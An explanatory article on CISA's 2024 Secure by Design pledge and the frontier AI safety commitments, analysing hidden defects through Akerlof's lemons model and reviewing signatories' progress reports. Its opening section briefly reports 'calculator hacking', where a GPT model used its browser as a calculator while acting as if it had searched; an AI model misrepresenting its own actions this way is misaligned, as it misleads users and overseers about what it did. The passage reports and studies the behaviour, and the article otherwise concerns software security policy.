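# The Secure by Design pledge and frontier AI safety commitments: two sets of voluntary promises about hidden defects

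## Hidden defects and why governments ask for voluntary promises

The Secure by Design pledge is a list of seven security goals that software companies can sign without legal obligation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched it in May 2024. Developers of the most capable AI models made comparable promises to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. Both sets of promises deal in part with flaws that customers cannot find by using a product.

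One such flaw remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw only after an AI model built by Anthropic found it.

A milder example comes from AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found that an audit method they developed later would have caught it before release.

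People using either product normally would have noticed nothing wrong. Here, a hidden defect is a flaw in a product that causes no visible failure until something triggers or exposes it. Calculator hacking is also an alignment flaw, meaning a tendency of an AI model to pursue something other than what its developer intended. Because buyers and users cannot see either defect, the makers earn little by removing them.

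### Why makers underinvest in what buyers cannot see

The standard account of this problem is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer does not. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

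Akerlof's worked example shows that hidden quality can stop trade entirely. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price p (up to 2), only owners of cars with quality p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for something worth 0.75p, and this is true at every price, so nobody trades. The lost gains from trade average half a unit of value per car.

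Real markets for used cars exist, and Akerlof said he chose the example for clarity, not realism. His point that sellers go unrewarded for quality buyers cannot see also applies to software. Anderson made this connection in 2001, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. If one of two rival firms spends an extra year reviewing its code, customers can compare the two products' features and speed but cannot count the vulnerabilities left in each, so the careful firm cannot charge for the extra year of work.

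Some evidence suggests that makers leave even well-understood defects in place. In 2007 MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of defect, all of them preventable. *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, by Easterly, who was CISA's director when the pledge began, notes that ten of the 13 were still on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024. These defects may be less common than they were in 2007, but ignorance is a poor explanation for their survival. Easterly hoped that customers would come to demand safer software as Americans had once demanded safer cars. The comparison is limited because customers can't check software for defects as easily as drivers can check a car for seat belts. CISA has tried to help by giving customers questions to ask their suppliers.

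Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows what it is selling. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as their customers. The essay *The Market for Silver Bullets* develops this argument at more length. The blog post cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the companies' incidents varied widely in number and cost. The survey is evidence more about the users of security products than about the sellers, and the blogger conceded that it did not settle the matter.

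The cases above are better evidence for the objection. OpenBSD's own developers did not know about their bug. Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that nearly every major video service relies on, that no automated test or human reviewer had found in 16 years. OpenAI's researchers worked from real conversations but still forecast that a later model, GPT-5.4, would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the measured rate was 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product.

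The incentive is no better when neither the maker nor its customers know about a defect. What a maker knows depends on how hard it looks, and customers will not pay for a search whose results they cannot judge. The search need not be very expensive, since the thousand AI runs that found the OpenBSD bug and produced several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Unknown defects do need a different remedy, because a duty to disclose only helps with defects the maker already knows about. The maker has to promise to look for the others.

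The second economic reason is that much of the harm falls on other people. Anderson expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails, and his main example was fraud at cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. US banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways too, but the pattern fits the theory.

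Defects can also harm people who did not buy the software. Anderson reported the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Competition adds to the problem. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, it often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch. These conditions favour early entrants, so a firm that ships first and repairs later may be acting rationally.

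Anderson was writing long before today's AI industry, but much of this applies to it. Training a leading model costs far more than serving one additional user, developers race to release new models, and a person harmed by someone else's misuse of a model may never have dealt with its developer.

### What a government gains from a promise, and what it gives up

Akerlof wrote that government intervention may leave everyone better off where private and social returns differ. He also described remedies that markets and professions had already developed: a guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name gives disappointed buyers a way to punish the seller, and a licence certifies a level of skill. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, usually to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. It works a little like a brand name because the company stakes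 its reputation on it, but unlike a guarantee, it does not make the seller pay for defects.

The most obvious appeal of voluntary promises to a government is speed. Seven AI companies took on the White House commitments "immediately" in July 2023, according to the fact sheet archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration was still drafting an executive order and only intended to pursue legislation. The law firm Pillsbury described the commitments as a guidepost for the industry until Congress passed a law on AI.

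Promises are also easier to adapt than statutes. CISA let each company that signed the pledge decide how best to meet its goals, on the understanding that the company would show its progress publicly. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's copy, allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The companies that signed in Seoul included firms based in the United States, Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China, and no single legislature could have put the same duties on all of them so quickly.

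Voluntary promises are hard to enforce. The pledge's goals are not legally binding, and CISA would have little recourse if companies picked only the ones they liked, as a reporter pointed out in ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*. The British government had faced a similar problem before the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major AI developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

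A government also gives up some control over the content, because companies can decline to sign what they dislike. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed that the White House text left open how companies should decide whether to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The seven companies disagreed on this question. Ee and O'Brien were also unsure whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it, and how much force they would have without a law behind them. A promise can give legislators a tested text to work from, but it can also give them a reason to delay.

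### Six questions to ask of any promise

Voluntary promises differ greatly in how much they specify. Asking the same six questions about each promise makes the differences easier to see.

1. What is the goal? A company can promise to publish a policy or to reduce a type of flaw, and it can do the former without making any product safer.
2. What is the measure? If a company picks its own measure, it can pick one that flatters it. Two companies may also report figures that nobody can compare.
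3. What is the deadline? CISA gave signatories of the pledge a year from the date of signing, and the Seoul signatories had until the next AI summit, in France. The White House commitments began at once, which leaves no obvious date for judging them.
4. Who reports? Usually the company does, since it has the data, and it then also decides what to leave out.
5. Who checks? Verification here means a check by someone other than the company of whether it kept its promise.
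6. What happens on failure? The answer may be a legal penalty, a lost contract, bad publicity or nothing.

It matters who pays for a security evaluation. Anderson compared two schemes for evaluating computer products. Under the older US scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it meant to use itself. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and so has a motive to choose the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer scheme and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are likely to look worse than the average one, but the conflict of interest exists in every evaluation the vendor pays for.

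### Terms and dates

Several terms of art come up repeatedly in the promises and in what companies have reported about them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Measurable progress | The pledge's standard of success, which each signatory may choose how to show |
| Vulnerability class | A family of security flaws with one root cause, which a design change can prevent together. One example is SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input |
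| CVE | A public record of one vulnerability (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) |
| CWE | The code in a CVE that names the type of weakness behind it (Common Weakness Enumeration) |
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | A login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A company's published permission for outsiders to test its products and report flaws without facing a lawsuit |
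| Frontier AI developer | A company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which AI risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does at that level |

The meaning of "frontier" differs slightly between documents. Ee and O'Brien point out that the White House text covered models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, which excluded models already on the market. The Seoul definition covers any highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

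The three promises followed one another within ten months:

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announce commitments at the White House on safety testing, security and public trust.
- 8 May 2024: CISA announces the first 68 signatories of the Secure by Design pledge.
- 21 May 2024: The British and South Korean governments announce that 16 companies have agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and will each publish a safety framework.

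Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three, although Amazon joined the pledge through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Both 2024 lists grew afterwards. More than 250 companies had signed the pledge by the time Easterly wrote about it, and the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more AI companies had joined by 7 February 2025.

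## What the 2024 Secure by Design pledge asked of software makers

A software maker that signed CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* took on seven goals and had a year to work on them. The verbs in the pledge determine how much each company promised.

### What a signature commits a company to

The pledge covers software for organisations: programs they install themselves, cloud services, and software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs and customers use over the internet. It excludes physical products and consumer products, although companies may report progress on them. Netgear, TP-Link and Zyxel, which are best known for routers, appear in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, so a buyer cannot assume that the pledge covers a product just because its maker is on the list.

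The exclusion drew a complaint at a congressional hearing in December 2024, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025). Shane Fry, whose company RunSafe Security works on critical infrastructure, said that it ruled out most industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and waterworks. None of their major manufacturers had signed. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet, who co-led the industry's side of the drafting, replied that such equipment can stay in service for 30 years and that its operators put safety and reliability ahead of security. He thought an early attempt to extend the pledge to this equipment had not worked.

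For products that are in scope, a signatory promises a "good-faith effort" to work towards all seven goals over the following year. What it should do after that depends on how things went:

- If it made measurable progress on a goal, it should publicly document how, within a year of signing.
- If it did not, CISA encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what got in the way, and to publish its approach so that others can learn from it.
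- If it already met the goal before signing, it should publicly describe how. CISA welcomes further work but does not ask for it.

So "should" applies only to companies with something good to report. A company that tried and failed can tell CISA privately, or tell no one, without breaking its promise, which makes silence hard to interpret. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an interview at the six-month mark, Cable, who helped lead the pledge at CISA, said the agency was preparing a web page with links to companies' reports, where a missing report would be evident. A company with no report there might still have kept to the pledge's text.

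Signatories also decide how to meet each goal and how to show that they have met it. They can act on all their products, or start with a few and publish a roadmap for the rest. CISA set no baseline and no minimum amount of progress. Raising the share of customers who use multi-factor authentication (MFA) from 2% to 3% would count as measurable progress, as would raising it from 20% to 90%.

Richberg told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CISA insisted on an "all or nothing" pledge, so that no company could sign up for only the four goals it found easy. But he also said that progress was not mandatory. A signatory that makes an honest attempt at every goal may still fall short of any of them.

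### The seven goals

Four of the goals concern features that a customer can see, two concern documents that a company publishes, and one concerns the number of hidden flaws in the software.

| Goal | What the signatory undertakes to show within a year | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Actions that measurably increase its use | Visible feature |
| Default passwords | Measurable progress in reducing them | Visible feature |
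| Vulnerability classes | Actions towards a significant, measurable reduction in one or more classes | Number of hidden flaws |
| Security patches | Actions that measurably increase installation by customers | Visible feature |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A published policy | Published document |
| CVE records | Complete and timely public records of vulnerabilities | Published document |
| Evidence of intrusions | A measurable increase in customers' ability to gather it | Visible feature |

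**Multi-factor authentication (MFA).** MFA prevents an attacker from logging in with just a stolen password. A company can turn MFA on by default, or repeatedly remind users who have not set it up, which CISA compares to a seat belt chime. It can also let customers of the basic version log in through their own identity provider. As evidence, CISA suggests publishing adoption figures broken down by type of user and type of MFA. It also accepts a blog post, or participation in technical standards work if the company shows how that work will lead to progress.

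Any form of MFA counts, including codes sent by text message, which attackers can intercept. Richberg said the drafters had discussed requiring methods that resist phishing, such as a login cryptographically tied to the user's phone, but decided that small start-ups would find this too hard. The subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked whether a minimum standard for security should itself be secure. Richberg correctly answered that any second factor is better than a password alone. But Heather Adkins of Google pointed out that passkeys, which replace the password with a credential that resists phishing, had by then become the most usable option as well as a far safer one. Her point weakens the case for the weaker requirement, at least for products sold in 2024 and later.

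CISA defines **default passwords** as passwords that are the same across every copy of a product, so anyone who learns one can try it on all the others. The maker can fix this by giving each copy its own random password, having the installer create one, or issuing a setup password that expires. As evidence, the company can choose to publish a blog post, a count of products that still have default passwords, or a count of customers who have moved off them. The count of customers is the most informative, because changing the next release doesn't change the passwords on copies already in use.

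The pledge's goal on vulnerability classes is to prevent all flaws of one kind at once, including those nobody has found. SQL injection, for example, works when a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command for its database. A parametrised query sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. A company that enforces such queries throughout its code no longer has to find each vulnerable web form.

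This goal is the most cautiously worded of the seven. A signatory has to show "actions taken toward enabling a significant measurable reduction", but not the reduction itself, and it chooses which class of vulnerability to address. CISA would accept a blog post on the past year's work, perhaps with an analysis of the root causes of the company's CVEs over time. It would also accept a roadmap for moving to memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, which prevent a program from misusing memory in ways that attackers exploit. A company can publish such a roadmap before it has removed any flaws.

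Accepting plans is practical because rewriting software is slow and expensive. Fry told the House Committee on Homeland Security that memory-safety flaws make up about 70% of vulnerabilities in software written in the older languages C and C++, but that his company had needed about six months to rewrite even its relatively small code base in Rust. He also cited an estimate of $40 trillion to $70 trillion for rewriting the software in critical infrastructure. That estimate is a rough analogy with the Year 2000 problem and deserves little weight, but few large companies could rewrite their code in a year. When asked which goal was hardest, all four witnesses chose this one. Richberg said the drafters had meant it as the stretch goal for companies like Fortinet and Google.

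Srinivas Mukkamala, a former chief product officer at the software company Ivanti, objected that CISA had not defined the classes of vulnerability or listed the most important ones. A signatory could therefore work on a class that is easy to fix but that attackers seldom exploit. Published rankings would not fully solve this, because a type of memory error that MITRE ranked 20th among the most dangerous was, by his analysis, the top target of ransomware gangs and other attackers.

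**Security patches.** A patch protects only the customers who install it. Companies can install patches automatically, provide them for more versions of a product, or warn buyers when support will end. A cloud provider can patch its own servers and spare its customers the work. A company can show its progress with the percentage of users on each version of a product, or with a blog post about what it did to make patching easier. These steps shorten the time in which attackers can use a flaw the maker has already found and fixed, but they don't address undiscovered flaws.

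The **vulnerability disclosure policy** is the only goal with a plain pass or fail because, as Richberg put it, a company either writes one or doesn't. The policy has to let the public test the company's products, rule out legal action against people who follow it in good faith, give them a clear way to report what they find, and allow them to disclose it publicly in line with established practice. Publishing the policy can bring in reports of flaws the company had missed. But Adkins warned that a company that opens such a programme before improving its software will receive thousands of reports of problems it already knew about.

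Signatories promise to include in every CVE record a CWE code for the type of weakness and a CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) code for the affected product. They also promise to issue CVEs promptly for at least the critical and high-impact vulnerabilities that customers have to patch or that attackers are known to have exploited. This includes flaws the company found itself and could otherwise fix quietly. The minimum doesn't cover flaws in a cloud service that the provider fixes before anyone exploits them, though Cable told The Record that Microsoft and several others had gone further.

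Richberg's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security explained why patches need honest labels. Large organisations often test a patch before installing it, and lack the staff to test them all. If a vendor describes a security fix as a "performance enhancement", a customer may skip it without knowing the risk. The CWE lets outsiders track the types of flaw in a company's products over time. CISA cautions against reading CVE counts as a bad sign, because they may rise at first as a company's security improves.

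**Evidence of intrusions.** Logs help a customer see whether somebody broke in and what they did. CyberScoop's *Dozens of tech companies pledge to build safer, more secure tech* connected this goal to a 2023 breach of Microsoft, in which hackers linked to China stole emails from senior officials at the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft offered its more detailed logs only to premium customers, which obscured the extent of the breach. At the conference where CISA launched the pledge, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, complained that many cloud providers delete logs after 90, 60 or even 15 days.

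CISA suggests that companies include logs of logins, data access and changes to settings in the basic version of a product, and keep cloud logs for a set time, such as six months, at no extra charge. A company can show progress by documenting its logging policy or publishing a roadmap for better logs. Better logs can reveal that someone has exploited a flaw in the software, though they do not reduce the number of flaws.

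The pledge lists a blog post as an example of evidence for five of its seven goals, all except those on CVE records and evidence of intrusions. Blog posts can be rigorous, and CISA hoped they would include statistics, but they have no common format. A customer comparing two vendors may find one post that reports MFA adoption by administrators and another that describes a new login screen.

Evidence about hidden flaws is the hardest to check. Cable told The Record that CISA could use public data to track CVE records and disclosure policies. The agency had no single source of data on default passwords or on whether companies had reduced classes of vulnerability, so for those it would rely on what companies published about themselves.

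### How the wording was negotiated

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 with a white paper written with other US agencies and foreign governments. The paper followed a White House strategy that called for shifting the burden of security from users to the organisations best able to carry it. Richberg told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the paper gave neither software makers nor their customers an adequate road map, and that this mattered more for customers. In late 2023 CISA started work on a pledge with the IT Sector Coordinating Council, the industry's formal channel to the agency.

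According to Richberg, CISA drafted the pledge but was open to industry's views on its content and structure, and the two sides reworked it five or six times. They agreed that the pledge would set goals and let each company decide how to meet them. They wanted goals that a small business could reach but that left room for a large one to improve, and results that companies could share with the public. They saw the first pledge as a proof of concept that would probably be revised.

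Other accounts suggest that CISA gave up more than this description implies. WIRED's *The U.S. Government Is Asking Big Tech To Promise Better Cybersecurity* (2024), citing an industry official, reported that the agency had wanted firm metrics but dropped them, along with several goals. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that executives had pushed back on the original vision, which had firmer commitments than the final text. Companies worried that CISA was in effect trying to regulate software security, and complained that the young agency was overstepping.

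These versions are compatible. Richberg helped write the text and had reason to stress cooperation, and an official who describes concessions may want credit for winning them. Schwartz and O'Grady wrote in *CISA promotes secure by design principles with industry pledge* that another industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, had worked with CISA on the pledge and was happy that the agency took industry's feedback. Cable told The Record that the pledge could succeed only if CISA found it suitably ambitious and companies felt comfortable signing it. CISA could not compel anyone to sign, so it had to give the companies' comfort a good deal of weight.

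### Wide uptake and what it cost

If the loose wording was meant to attract signatures, it worked. The list grew from 68 companies at the launch on 8 May 2024 to 248 six months later, according to The Record. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the total at about 300 by April 2025, though Cybersecurity Dive, covering the same resignations, gave it only as more than 250. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), from the security firm Bright Defense, put the number on CISA's page at 367 in June 2026.

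The signatories also differ widely. Cable mentioned makers of traditional installed software, SaaS companies and the largest cloud providers, and said that some goals were easier for some of them. For example, a SaaS company can install patches on its own servers, while a company whose customers run its software themselves has to persuade thousands of administrators to install them. A single numerical target for patching would be trivial for the first company and perhaps impossible for the second.

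CISA's officials also thought that agreement had to come before stricter demands. Lauren Zabierek, a senior adviser at the agency, told CyberScoop that people had to believe in the idea of a safer car before anyone could make one, and that CISA saw the pledge as the beginning of a process. At the hearing, Garbarino argued that the initiative had worked because it was voluntary, and that the government risked losing companies' cooperation if it imposed requirements they could not meet.

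Mukkamala told the same House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that "We can't afford good faith in safety." He said vendors had also promised to follow Build Security In, a voluntary programme that the Department of Homeland Security and Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2005, and that nearly 20 years later the government was asking for much the same thing. He wanted each signatory to list which of its products were covered and which were not, and to give a clear timeline for fixing old and vulnerable software. At the launch, Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had doubted that the pledge would change the whole industry or have much influence on security chiefs' decisions, according to IT Brew's *CISA secure by design pledge endorsed by dozens of major tech* (2024).

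An easier promise will attract more companies whether or not it improves their software, so the number of signatories does not settle this disagreement. Even with its loose terms, the pledge did not attract everyone. When CISA's list of signers had 267 names, it included Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce but not Oracle, SAP or Adobe. A large share of the signers were security companies, which have their own reasons to sign. Fry said it would have felt hypocritical for a security company like his not to do the work.

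Loose wording also limits what buyers can learn from the pledge. In Akerlof's market for used cars, sellers of good cars lose out because buyers cannot tell which cars are good. A signature would help buyers if careless companies found it hard to sign, but they can sign this pledge almost as easily as careful ones. Buyers therefore have to get any useful information from the progress reports. Richberg hoped customers would ask for them. Few of the executives he spoke to had heard of Secure by Design, though nearly all were interested in considering it when choosing products.

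The variety among signatories is a good argument against uniform targets but a weaker one against uniform measures. CISA could have asked every company for the same few figures, such as the share of administrators using MFA or the share of customers on a fully patched version, and let each set its own target. A small start-up could have reported a low number, and customers could have compared it with other vendors' figures. Instead, each company chose what to measure. Each had one year from the day it signed, so the deadline for the first 68 was 8 May 2025.

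## What the pledge's signatories reported

Most companies that signed the pledge have no progress report that is easy to find. Six months after the launch, Cable told The Record that he had seen "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports showing measurable progress. By then 248 companies had signed, so he had seen reports from about 6% of them, with half of the first year still to go. He said the detail in the reports had pleasantly surprised him.

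CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, the web page that Cable had promised, listed about ten companies in June 2025, a month after the deadline for the first 68 signatories. Even if all the listed companies were among those 68, the page covered only about one in seven of them. A company could also be listed for doing very little. Amazon Web Services was listed for adding passkeys as a login option, and Ivanti for publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy and gaining the authority to issue its own CVE records.

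The page was incomplete. It listed fewer companies than Cable had counted the previous autumn, and it left out Google and the security company Sophos, although both had published reports covering all seven goals. Bugcrowd, a signatory that runs bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding flaws), praised Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta for sharing their progress, but the page listed none of them. Adding these five companies, Microsoft and Bugcrowd brings the total to about 17, out of roughly 300 signatories in spring 2025. The true number is probably higher. Many companies also still had time to report, since one that signed in November 2024 had until November 2025.

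Nobody seems to have published a fuller count. Easterly wrote for CISA that "more and more companies" were reporting, but gave no number. Bright Defense gave a total for signatories in June 2026, but not for reports. Some of the work never became public. Cable described monthly meetings at which about two signatories presented their progress to some 150 people, under a rule against quoting speakers by name.

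### What eight companies measured

Customers can learn much more from some of the published reports than from others. Bugcrowd (2025) marked itself "Compliant" on all seven goals, although the pledge set no standard to comply with. Chainguard, which sells hardened software components, mostly described its methods in its one-year update.

Eight larger companies reported in more detail. AWS and Okta, which manages logins for other companies, described their progress in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Google published *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* in October 2024, and in 2025 Microsoft reviewed its first year under the pledge. *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes*, by Pulla, Trishna and Lilly of the internet company Cloudflare, covers a single goal. Fortinet's figures come from a company post, *Fortinet's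 Secure-by-Design Commitments* (2024), and from *CISA’s ‘Secure by Design’ Pledge*, by its security chief, Windsor (2025). The data company Snowflake published a series of announcements about its login rules.

Unlike the others, Sophos set out a specific promise for each goal (security chief McKerchar, in *Sophos Provides Progress on its Pledge to CISA’s Secure by Design Initiative*) and reviewed each one a year later (McKerchar (2025), in *Sophos’ Secure by Design 2025 Progress*).

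These are some of the main figures:

| Goal | Company | Figure | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | AWS | Nearly 700,000 customers used it for the first time in about six months | No earlier period | Total number of customers |
| MFA | Okta | 91% of administrators | Its own target of 100% | The rate before it signed |
| MFA | Fortinet | 95% of customers, for their cloud accounts | Nothing | The rate before it signed |
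| MFA | Google | More than 70% of regularly used accounts | Nothing | The rate among business customers |
| Vulnerability classes | Google | 90% fewer cross-site scripting flaws in core products | Ten years earlier | Change since it signed |
| Vulnerability classes | Cloudflare | 79% fewer passwords and keys left in code | The previous quarter | The number of cases |
| Security patches | Fortinet | Almost 200,000 upgrades in a few days | About 40,000 a month | Release dates |
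| Security patches | Sophos | 99.41% of firewalls get urgent fixes automatically | 99.26% a year earlier | Little, though the rate had almost no room to rise |

Figures on MFA are common, probably because a company can get them from its own login system, but they are hard to compare. AWS started counting in April 2024, a month before the pledge. It began requiring MFA for administrator accounts that July, so many customers probably enrolled because they had to. Requiring MFA is a good way to meet the goal. However, AWS's figure of 700,000 can't be converted into a rate without the total number of customers. Google's figure mainly describes consumers, whereas the pledge is about software for organisations. Google planned to make MFA mandatory for its cloud customers during 2025 but did not say how many already used it.

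Since October 2024, Microsoft has required MFA on the websites where administrators manage Azure, Entra and Intune, three of its cloud services. It gave no adoption rate for any of them, but it reported that almost half of the users who contribute code on GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, had turned MFA on.

Sophos measured MFA use by type, as CISA had suggested. It introduced passkeys to its management console in late 2024, and by July 2025 they accounted for more than 20% of logins. It also stopped accepting codes sent by text message, the weak form of MFA that the pledge allows.

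Snowflake promised a rule instead of a rate. In late 2024 Snowflake announced that, as part of its commitment to the pledge, it would block logins with only a password by November 2025. When Cybersecurity Dive asked how many customers still logged in that way, the company declined to answer. The date then slipped:

- In May 2025 Snowflake (2025) began enforcing MFA in its main web interface, but exempted logins through other tools, such as Microsoft's Power BI, until March 2026.
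- In October 2025 the company moved the final date from August 2026 to October 2026, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. It said customers had found the original schedule too complex.

The rule is still strong because it will eventually cover everyone who logs in with a password. But the final date was almost a year later than Snowflake had promised. A customer who relied on CISA's progress page in June 2025 would have seen the November 2025 promise but no mention of the exemption.

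Fortinet published the clearest before-and-after comparison, which covered patches. It asked customers why they did not install updates, and their most common answers were that they feared disrupting a working network or had no time. In response, it began to label each release "mature" if it contained only bug fixes, or "feature" if it also added new functions. It also turned on automatic updates by default for its smaller devices. These updates move a device only to the next stable release in the same series, and the customer can switch them off.

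Customers had made about 40,000 upgrades a month to version 7.2.5, even though it fixed a serious flaw. When the automatic upgrade system first ran, for version 7.2.7, almost 200,000 devices upgraded within days. A difference in urgency between the two releases is unlikely to explain the whole increase. By November 2025, Windsor said more than a million devices had been updated this way.

Sophos had much less room to improve. The share of its firewalls getting automatic fixes rose by only 0.15 percentage points, but this cut the share not getting them by about a fifth, from 0.74% to 0.59%. Its other promise on patches was to let customers schedule full firmware updates by September 2025. *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026) reports that this feature was due in August 2026, eleven months late.

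Microsoft reported "measurable increases" in patch installation but gave no figure for them. It did say that Hotpatch, which updates Windows without a restart, cut the time customers take to adopt security updates by 60%.

Descriptions were more common for the goals on default passwords, CVE records and logs. Fortinet, Google and Sophos all said they do not use default passwords, and a company with none has no progress to measure. On logs, Fortinet added a check for unauthorised changes to a device's files, and Okta recorded more kinds of event. Neither company measured whether customers had become better at finding intruders. Sophos had promised to make its logs easier to export by July 2025. It missed that date, and McKerchar attributed the delay to the company's purchase of Secureworks, another security company.

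In an unusual admission, Sophos's McKerchar wrote that some flaws the company's own staff had found never received a CVE. Sophos promised to publish one for every serious flaw it found internally, and changed its procedures to do so. A year later it had found none that qualified. An outsider cannot tell from that whether its products had no such flaws or its search missed them.

### Evidence about hidden flaws

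The pledge's goal on vulnerability classes matters most for hidden defects. Only Google and Cloudflare reported a reduction in numbers, and Google's evidence is much better than Cloudflare's.

Google began working on SQL injection in 2013. Until then, preventing these flaws had depended on each programmer remembering to handle visitors' input safely. Google redesigned its main databases to accept only a special type of text, which its tools build safely. Code that sends anything else does not compile, so it cannot run. Security experts must approve each of the few exceptions. Google reported no SQL injection flaws in the hundreds of applications that use this system over the following decade.

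Google took a similar approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. Over three years, hundreds of complex applications built with its safer tools together produced less than one report of such a flaw per year. On Android, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This share could have fallen partly because other kinds of flaw became more common.

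Google paid outside researchers about $10 million for finding flaws in 2023 alone, so the lack of reports isn't because nobody looked hard. This makes the figures more convincing evidence that the method works, but they are weak evidence about the pledge because nearly all of the work came before the pledge.

Cloudflare's figures are more recent but harder to interpret. The company scans every proposed change to its code for passwords, keys and other "secrets" that programmers have left in it, and for injection flaws, such as SQL injection. New scanning rules only monitor at first. Once the security team has tuned them to reduce false alarms, they block any change that triggers them.

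Pulla and colleagues reported that blocking flawed changes reduced secrets by 79% and "potential" injection flaws by 44% in the second half of 2024. They gave no absolute numbers, so the 79% could be a fall from 100 cases to 21 or from 10,000 to 2,100. The "potential" flaws may be the scanner's own alerts, in which case tuning the scanner to raise fewer false alarms would lower the count without making any code safer. Blocking flawed changes is still sensible, because it prevents some flaws from reaching customers.

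The other companies described work in progress. Microsoft required all its applications to use the same login library and was moving more of its code to Rust. A year and a half after the pledge's launch, Windsor said Fortinet had "begun removing" SQL injection flaws and buffer overflows, a type of memory error, but he gave no figure for how many were left.

Sophos moved parts of its firewall software into separate compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the rest. In 2026 its engineers used AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to search the firewall's source code for flaws and try them out on real devices. According to McKerchar, earlier redesign work of this kind had already eliminated the most serious flaw they found from current releases, so customers with up-to-date software were protected from it before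 Sophos knew it existed. This is one case, chosen by the company, and Sophos had yet to publish the details. But it illustrates the purpose of this goal, which is to prevent unknown flaws, and a count of fixed bugs would not have captured it.

### Would the companies have made these changes anyway?

Many of the improvements in these reports began before May 2024. The pledge allows this, because CISA asked companies that already met a goal only to describe how they did so. Google said it was describing what it had accomplished over two decades. AWS's security chief told The Record that the company was already "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords, published a disclosure policy and added CWE codes to its CVE records. Sophos already required MFA for all users.

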